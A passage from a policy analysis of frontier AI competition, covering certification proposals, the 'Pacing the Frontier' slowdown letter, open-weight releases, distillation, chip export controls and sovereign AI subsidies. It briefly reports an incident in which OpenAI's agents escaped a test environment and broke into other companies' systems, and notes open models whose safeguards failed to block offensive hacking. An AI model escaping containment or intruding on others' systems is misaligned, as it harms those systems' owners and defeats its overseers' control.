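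- Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum, led by the United States and similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". The size of this disadvantage depends on how the rules are designed. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* would exempt non-frontier models from start-ups and universities, and let any organisation become a "Frontier Lab" by meeting the benchmarks. But the industry would provide most of the funding and the existing frontier labs would help to develop the first tests, so incumbents could shape what newcomers must pass, even without intending to. To counter this,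 Hassabis proposes including independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and later using tests that the labs have not seen. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the FINRA model within days.

Two other proposals affect entry in less obvious ways. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan would combine the laws of California, New York and Illinois into a single federal law that overrides state laws. One set of rules costs less to follow than several, which helps a small firm more than a large one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have frontier developers set up channels for reporting distillation to a government agency. Such reporting could protect secrets, but it would also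 help the leading developers block one of the cheapest ways of catching up with them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the government's own framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems. But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, which left "state of the art" undefined. The benchmark for dangerous cyber skills is also classified under the executive order. A newcomer close to the frontier therefore can't easily tell whether its next model will face a month-long review, while the companies at the government's meetings have a better idea.

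At the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, so the labs want a neutral party to hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) connects the statement to an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

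The critics had different objections. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who said that the labs "could just stop". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes others' fear that incumbents would get the government to block anyone not yet at the frontier. It also cites Adam Thierer, who called a global gatekeeper for AI a troubling development.

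The list of signatories is some evidence against the moat theory, since it includes John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab, one of the newcomers that a moat would keep out. The labs also made sacrifices. By August OpenAI was pausing work on some models, and *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists the possible explanations as an attempt to keep competitors out, a wish to spend less before going public, a shortage of computing power, or real alarm at the models' behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the last reason, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

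Whether a slowdown would protect the leading labs depends more on which labs it binds than on why the leaders asked for it. Suppose a leader scores 100 on a capability scale, a follower scores 80, and both gain 5 points a month, so the follower is four months behind. If a rule limits both to 1 point a month, the follower is 20 months behind, and the critics are right that the slowdown protects the leader. If the rule binds only labs at the frontier, the follower keeps gaining 5 points a month and catches up in five months. Hassabis's plan is of the second kind because his standards body would coordinate a slowdown only among the Frontier Labs.

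A limit on spending could even increase the number of developers. In the larger market of the Sutton example, capping each firm's spending on quality at $10 billion a year, instead of $40 billion, would leave room for eight firms instead of four. A freeze would then make entry easier, as long as newcomers were also allowed to spend up to the limit.

### When a barrier would be a benefit

If having fewer developers improves safety, the fact that safety rules keep firms out could be a reason to have them, or even to cap the number of licences to train frontier models, as in Stigler's example. Critics of the rules usually assume that keeping firms out is a drawback.

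In Gan's model, refusing to license a fourth lab makes the other three race less hard, unless protection from newcomers enlarges the prize too much. If the prize grows from three times a lab's other stake to more than about 5.8 times, three protected labs race harder than four unprotected ones would. A government could prevent this by taxing the extra profit or auctioning the licences every few years, though an auction would favour whichever lab expected to gain most from winning the race.

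In Polborn's model, by contrast, a newcomer does harm only if it is more eager to win than the existing developers, given the parameter values he considers plausible. This favours licensing any developer that meets a demanding standard over capping the number of developers.

Supporters of either view could accept such a licence, because it keeps out careless developers without fixing the number of careful ones in advance. But it is hard to design, partly because testing a model doesn't show how much risk its developer will take with the next one. A licence to sell in the United States would also not cover models that a lab used only internally, and OpenAI's July incident involved an unreleased research prototype. A licence to train would cover such models, but the regulator would have to judge newcomers before they had built anything, and only incumbents would have a record to show.

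## Whether open-weight releases add competitors or weaken the race

A licence could control who trains frontier models, but not who uses a model after its developer publishes the weights. Publishing weights gives many more people a capable model. It also makes the next model cheaper for other developers to build and cuts the profit from being ahead.

Wider access does not by itself change the number of frontier developers, because running or adapting a published model is not the same as training one at the frontier. Open releases can raise the number by making development cheaper, or reduce it by lowering profit. In the free-entry formula (N = √k − 1, rounded down, where N is the number of developers and k is the size of the market divided by the fixed cost), a market with k = 64 supports seven developers. If open releases halve the fixed cost, it supports ten. If they halve the paying market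 instead, it supports four, and if they halve both, it still supports seven.

Open-weight releases save followers more work than they save leaders. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from the bulk of its data. Another company with enough chips and skill could have started from K3's public weights and skipped the earlier stage, but it would have started behind the leaders and with only part of Moonshot's method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Brookings notes, however, that many Chinese developers publish detailed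 technical reports, so some of the method spreads too.

So far, open releases have coincided with more developers behind the frontier, but not more at it. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, three days after K3 appeared. Thinking Machines Lab released an open model that same week, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Neither of the two American companies is among the nine developers near the frontier.

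### If every finding were public

Sharing findings could slow the race by removing labs' reason to hurry. Gan analyses an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All the labs then work from a shared frontier, which advances with the average of their research.

Consider a lab that cuts its research by enough to delay its own frontier by a month. If the labs' findings are private, the lab loses r to discounting and falls behind its rivals, while the industry's hazard falls by only V/N. If the findings are public, everyone arrives 1/N of a month later. The lab then loses only r/N, no rival gets ahead of it, and the hazard still falls by V/N. It accepts the delay if

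V/N ≥ r/N, or V ≥ r

A single decision-maker running all the labs would apply the same hurdle. For three labs, the hurdle drops from 8.3 to 0.25 per cent a month. The labs then cut capability research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, which brings the risk to 6 per cent, the same as under the strictest common rule, without any rule on speed. If the prize no longer depended on speed but findings stayed private, the risk would be 12 per cent, because each lab would still ignore two-thirds of the hazard it adds.

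The condition determines only the labs' average research spending. All three could spend 0.06 per cent, or one could spend 0.18 per cent while the others waited for its results. The condition would also have to be enforced, since a lab that secretly withheld its findings could get ahead again.

Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal: delay, private research and foreign rivals. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and even a short delay matters if progress accelerates. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, the labs cover the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. If they published everything four months late, more than half of the scale would still be secret when they finished.

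A lab that keeps some of its research private still has a reason to race, even if it publishes the rest. In 2026 the leading labs keep most of their capability research private, and the companies that publish their strongest models are mostly behind them. Moonshot's releases, for example, don't stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from getting ahead of one another.

Foreign rivals could use published findings without slowing down or publishing anything themselves. Gan points out that sharing findings only within one country would require a way to keep foreigners from getting them. At present, though, open weights go mostly from China to the United States, since the strongest open models are Chinese and American labs can download them.

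### Weights that nobody can recall

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the opposing argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that sharing code and scientific results would keep competitors close together, and that a developer with a small lead cannot pause for safety without falling behind. But he thought openness would also make it less likely that one group would monopolise advanced AI. He was much more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which lets outsiders help and monitor developers but does less to speed up the competition.

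Bostrom was mainly concerned with research in progress. Publishing a finished model's weights adds a danger, because the developer can't take them back. If a hosted model proves dangerous, the company can withdraw it or block a user. Users who download the weights can also strip out the safeguards, though with K3 they may not have needed to. The Decoder reported that the British and American government institutes that test AI models found that K3's safeguards did not block work on software exploits or other offensive hacking.

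Moonshot tried another approach with K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would have less hacking ability to unlock. In the company's own tests, a version trained with that material exploited 90.5 per cent of a set of real software flaws and the released version 81 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for July's K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed only a small part of the improvement over K3.

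Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score available to the public from 90.5 to 85.7 per cent. An attacker can download whichever model is most useful, so the danger depends on the least careful release, much as in Polborn's model. Each additional open developer might be less careful than the rest.

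Withholding a model has drawbacks too, because it may delay defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how quickly different groups find a substitute for a withheld model, for instance by stealing it, copying it or using a foreign release. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers take an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. The table shows what an immediate release would add after one year.

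| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Increase from release |
|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

Releasing a model's weights helps petty criminals most, defenders less, and foreign intelligence services least. Whether release does more good than harm depends on how much damage each group can do or prevent, and on how much it matters that the decision can't be reversed. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

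One of the four policies is to give selected defenders the model early and publish it later. The lag between closed and open models can have a similar effect if defenders get the closed model first. Suppose defenders need six months on average to put protections in place, and an equally capable open model appears after five months. With Commey's baseline rate for well-resourced attackers, a defender has a 48 per cent chance of being ready before either the attackers or the public has the capability.

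Supporters of openness reply that it allows outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine a published model without the developer's permission, and can keep studying it if the developer loses interest or closes. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits. These benefits come mostly from access to the model itself and do not require the leading labs to publish how they will build the next one.

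Supporters also argue that openness spreads power. Third Way, an American think tank, expects open models to make it less likely that one chatbot corners the consumer market. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, compares the leading AI companies to the company that once tried to control access to the web. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps it even if the developer raises prices or cuts off its country. But the hospital still depends on a developer for the next model, and developers can stop releasing model weights. Open models limit the leading lab's power only while they are nearly as capable as its models.

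### How far behind open models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI did this with a general index of capability, as did the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover hacking. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine benchmarks with public data and eight with private data.

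| Source | What the tests cover | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
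| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers tune their models to familiar tests. The rankings of October 2026 fit this explanation. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis scored Moonshot's K3.1 Pro at 55 when it appeared, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 53. Four days later, on the revised index with harder tests, Moonshot's best model ranked below Google's.

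The gap has fluctuated rather than narrowed steadily. Raschka calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, K3 was 95 days behind, K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. These figures compare only publicly available models, so the true lag is longer if a closed lab had a stronger model in-house for months before releasing it.

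In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Its later tests suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June. But even with a constant gap, increasingly powerful hacking tools become public as the frontier advances.

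Open models also put pressure on prices. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). By contrast, it believed nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work.

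### Copying the leaders

Followers also learn from closed models through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. At an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each, these accounts might not stand out among busy customers. Labs commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but Anthropic says its competitors can use the method to acquire capabilities at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

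In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, went further. It names six developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of Chinese companies' strategy. Brookings disagrees that distillation fully explains their progress, arguing that it can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in the Chinese labs' papers.

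If the leaders slowed down, what happened next would depend partly on how much the followers rely on copying. A lab that mostly copies would catch up and then run out of stronger models to learn from, while a lab with its own research programme could overtake the leaders. If the agencies are right, the leaders would lose less of their position by pausing than Bostrom's argument suggests.

American labs have asked Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026), and have begun to make it harder. Anthropic now restricts access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, which are especially useful for training another model. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times less of this reasoning. Anthropic's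 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls the evidence early, and the company can measure only the copying it detects.

If the defences work, a follower would need at least ten times as many accounts to collect the same data, or would have to pay for more research of its own. Either would make it more expensive to stay near the frontier, so fewer companies could afford to. K3.1 Pro came out only 11 days after Anthropic announced its results, so its strong performance is weak evidence about whether the defences work. Better evidence that they do would be open models falling further behind the frontier in 2027.

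### Whether cheap followers slow the leaders down

Cheap followers reduce a leader's profit, but they can still increase its gain from building a better model. In this invented example, a better model costs $5 billion to build, and the figures are a leader's one-year profit before that cost, in billions of dollars.

| | Keeps its old model | Builds a better one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open follower | 10 | 16 | 6 |
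| Follower matches only the old model | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Follower also matches the better model after four months | 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

When a follower matches only the leader's old model, the leader has more reason to invest in a new one, because relying on the old model has become so unprofitable. The leader must stay ahead for at least seven and a half months to break even on that investment, so it loses money if the follower catches up after four.

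There is little sign so far that open releases have discouraged investment by the leading developers. Open models trailed the frontier by only three or four months on general tests in 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic kept at least tripling their spending on computing power each year. Customers may not see an open model with a similar score as an equal substitute, which would fit the wider gap on private benchmarks. The leaders may also be investing for a much larger prize later.

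In Gan's model, the effect on the race depends on whether the followers take more from the prize for the eventual leader (P) or from each lab's other stake (B). With three labs, his formula gives these results:

| Effect of open models | P as a multiple of B | Hurdle (% a month) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Halve both P and B | 3 | 8.3 | 75% |
| Cut P by two-thirds | 1 | 4.5 | 49% |
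| Halve B | 6 | 10.8 | 81% |

Open models slow the race only if they shrink the winner's prize by a larger proportion than the labs' other business. Today they compete most directly with the leading labs' older and cheaper models, so they may shrink that business proportionally more than the prize and make the labs race harder. They would slow the race if customers expected a free equivalent of even the winning system within months, because coming first would then be worth much less.

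A leader can also protect its advantage by selling weaker models and keeping the best one for its own research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view of what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that labs would withhold their largest models, partly because of the risk of distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from them. Others pointed to pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue and leaks by insiders.

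The interviews record expectations rather than what labs have done, but the faster rivals can copy what a lab sells, the more the lab gains by using a new model privately before selling it. This secrecy also makes an agreement to go slowly harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities. Open-weight followers could therefore make the leaders' race more dangerous even if they never catch up.

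## How export controls and sovereign AI programmes change the number

Governments can raise or lower the cost of entry. Export controls make it more expensive for foreign developers to compete, while subsidies and state-funded data centres cover some of domestic developers' costs. The United States has used export controls mainly to hold back Chinese labs. Several governments, including those of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, have started sovereign AI programmes, which use state backing to give a country its own models or computing capacity.

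### What American chip rules restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, which is above the 4,800 at which the strictest controls start.

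The United States has both tightened and relaxed its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, relaxed them in January for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

Until November 2026, these rules governed where a chip went but not who used it. The Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not bring into China.

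Chinese companies used this opening heavily. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two-thirds of this demand goes to Southeast Asia. There are no public figures on who uses the region's data centres, but she estimates that 32 per cent of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants.

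Some banned chips may also be reaching China itself. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to train a frontier model.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

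A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to rented chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that share work over a network count as one.

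Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 chips. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The rule therefore permits enough computing for small experiments but not for frontier training. Linked sites count together, so a lab can't stay under the limit by spreading one training run across several sites.

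Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so most of the rule's effect on Chinese labs can't appear before then.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that buy chips for use in those countries are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. A Brazilian start-up or a Malaysian state programme now needs US government permission to buy chips that Amazon can install there without it. The rule raises a barrier for possible newcomers that have no connection to China.

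Enforcement may be difficult. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. A company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, could have a reason to describe its training chips as recommendation chips. The Bureau has said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

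Controls also redirect chips to other customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) appeared alongside news that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting a B300 fell 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. One month's price change could have many causes, but if Chinese tenants leave permanently, chips should become cheaper for everyone else, including new labs.

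### What the controls have done to Chinese labs

Before the November rule, Chinese labs were catching up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. In October the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages depend on the choice of tests, and Chinese models did less well on the harder version of the Intelligence Index that came out that month. The figures show that Chinese labs could narrow the gap under the controls, but not how large it would have been without them.

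Chinese labs did much of their catching up by using chips more efficiently. Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* (2026) reports analysts' view that copying American models is not the only explanation. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. But copying also helps, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that this copying, known as distillation, could undercut the chip controls.

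The best evidence of harm comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for the story in The Business Times. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source said American labs' defences against distillation had contributed to the delay and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

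If each Moonshot release brings the same improvement as before, doubling the interval between releases would halve the company's rate of progress, and it would fall another half a month behind the frontier every month. Raschka's measurements put its best model three months behind in early December, so it would be about nine months behind by the end of 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. However, Moonshot's expectation assumes a complete cut-off, and a lab with twice as long between releases might make each one better.

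For China as a whole, the loss looks smaller. If its computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the worldwide rate for AI chips, losing 23 per cent of it would set China back by three and a half months. The leading labs would probably suffer more than this average suggests because, as Garcia Herrero points out, China mainly loses training capacity.

Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. By her figures, chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55 to 75 per cent below an H100, so a lab would need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace each H100. Their makers also have to compete with phone and car companies for limited production capacity at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer. The state is paying to change this. A national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024, and some local governments have cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips.

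### Fewer labs, a wider lead or two separate races

Export controls could raise or lower the number of developers. In the earlier example, the world market supports seven developers (k = 64 in the formula N = √k − 1). If that market splits for political reasons into two equal halves that don't buy from each other, each half has k = 32 and supports four developers, so the total rises to eight. If export controls then double the fixed cost in one half, that half supports only three. If its government pays half of the doubled cost, it supports four again.

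Export controls have not reduced the number of frontier developers so far. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded after the first controls took effect, and four Chinese developers were near the frontier in 2026. A severe chip shortage could still lead the Chinese government to pool the remaining chips in a single project. That would reduce the number, but whether it would be safer depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having fewer firms makes the race less risky. In Polborn's separate 2025 model, where the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, a contest between one Chinese and one American project can be more dangerous than one among today's nine developers.

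A wider American lead is the more likely result in the short run. Whether this reduces risk depends on who is in second place. Suppose that, in the version of *Racing to the Precipice* with public capabilities, the leader scores 0.90, a second American lab 0.80 and the best Chinese lab 0.75. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Lowering the Chinese lab's score to 0.50 doesn't change that chance, because the second American lab is still only 0.10 behind the leader.

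The American lead over China becomes important if the American labs agree to slow down together. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that policymakers should ask what the gap would be during such a slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips and distillation. The second part would slow down along with the American labs.

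The table shows how long Chinese labs would take to catch up if all American labs moved at half speed. In the last column, 40 per cent of Chinese progress depends on American progress. Both shares are invented.

| Gap at the start | All Chinese progress is homegrown | 40% depends on American labs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 30 months |

Controls that widened the gap from four months to nine would more than double the time available for safety work. But the benefit comes only if the American labs slow down. If they keep racing one another, they will reach dangerous capabilities just as early as before.

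Controls may also make the United States and China more hostile to each other. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a control that increased both the leader's lead and enmity by half would leave the leader's safety level unchanged. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a series of games between the two countries. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of new weapons or a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse.

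*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", the conditions under which rational competitors deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region instead of deterring the competitors. The model assumes that the winner gains a lot and everyone else gains little. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that assumption and argues that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, protects each country from a dominant rival with less risk than racing.

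If the race split in two, Chinese and American labs would have fewer customers to take from each other, which would remove one commercial reason to hurry. The military reasons would remain, and a catastrophe that began in one country could still reach the other. Inspectors would also find it harder to compare labs that used different chips and had no suppliers in common.

### How a subsidy can create a competitor

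The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in the 1980s how a subsidy can help a country's firm win profits from a foreign rival. Their idea became known as strategic trade theory. In this invented example, a European and an American lab each decide whether to compete in a market big enough to support only one of them. Each cell gives the European lab's profit first and the American lab's second, in billions of dollars.

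| | American lab competes | American lab stays out |
|---|---|---|
| European lab competes, no subsidy | −10, −10 | 40, 0 |
| European lab competes, subsidy of 15 | 5, −10 | 55, 0 |
| European lab stays out | 0, 40 | 0, 0 |

Without a subsidy, the European lab stays out if it expects the American lab to compete. With the subsidy, it earns at least 5 whatever the American lab does, so it competes. If the American lab has not yet spent its money, it sees this and stays out. European taxpayers pay 15 and their lab earns 55, so Europe gains 40.

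This works only if the subsidy changes the American lab's decision. If the lab has already sunk 30 into the market, it would lose 10 by staying but 30 by leaving, so it stays. The European lab then earns 5, including a subsidy of 15, and Europe as a whole loses 10. Frontier AI is closer to this second case, because the leading labs have already spent or committed large sums.

Brander and Spencer's *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (1985) models two firms already in the market that sell to a third country. If the price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and production costs nothing, each firm produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. A subsidy of 0.25 per unit raises the home firm's output to 0.5 and cuts its rival's to 0.25. The home country then earns 0.125 after paying for the subsidy, up from 0.111. These are the same outputs as when an incumbent commits to capacity before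 a newcomer enters, so the subsidy gives the home firm a credible commitment that it could not make alone.

The rival's government can subsidise too. When each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, each pays 0.2 per unit and each country gains only 0.08, less than with no subsidies. Total output rises by a fifth, so if output stands for computing power, both countries have paid to speed up the race.

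The case for subsidies also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if two rivals set prices instead of quantities, a government usually does better by taxing its own firm's exports. The tax commits the firm to a higher price, and its rival then charges more too. A government would have to know how AI labs compete before it could tell whether a subsidy would be worthwhile.

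### What happened with Airbus

Airbus is the standard test of the theory. European governments founded it around 1970 and funded its aircraft development with loans it could repay out of sales. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, simulated the market with and without Airbus's first aircraft, the A300. In their simulations, the A300 lowered prices for airlines and reduced Boeing's profits. Whether Europe gained overall after paying the subsidies depended on assumptions such as the discount rate.

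In *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004), Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7 per cent after the United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies in 1992, which suggests that buyers had been receiving part of the money. They also predicted that the A380, Airbus's largest aircraft, could take up to 14.8 percentage points of the long-range wide-bodied market from Boeing's 747, and would take even more from Airbus's own wide-bodied aircraft.

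The subsidies made Airbus a lasting competitor, but the number of manufacturers still fell. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, leaving Boeing and Airbus as the only two large producers. Airbus was only one of the causes, but a government that subsidises an entrant should not assume that all the existing firms will survive the new competition.

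A state backing a new AI lab would have to keep paying for new models until the lab had enough customers, because a frontier model earns most of its money within months. Staying at the frontier could cost about $25 billion a year, according to the rough estimate based on OpenAI's spending. Aircraft need a different kind of support. Airlines buy the same design for decades, so a government can pay to develop it once and wait for sales to grow. The A300 first flew in 1972, and Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

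### What sovereign programmes pay for

Most sovereign programmes spend far less than that. The figures here are from announcements between March 2024 and February 2026.

| Programme | Public money | Computing capacity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, meant to attract private money | Four or five planned sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | None of their own; European companies would use the sites |
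| South Korea's foundation-model competition | About $380 million | Chips that the state buys or rents for the teams | Several, the largest with 519 billion parameters |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | State-owned companies and investment funds; no single budget | A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi; American approval for up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips for one company in each country | Falcon, K2 Think, ALLaM |
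| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years | More than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, among others |

South Korea has the most explicit ambition to approach the frontier. In August 2025 its government began a programme with five teams, whose models were to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best. It planned to cut the field to two through regular reviews, so the state itself set the number of developers. It also wanted the teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

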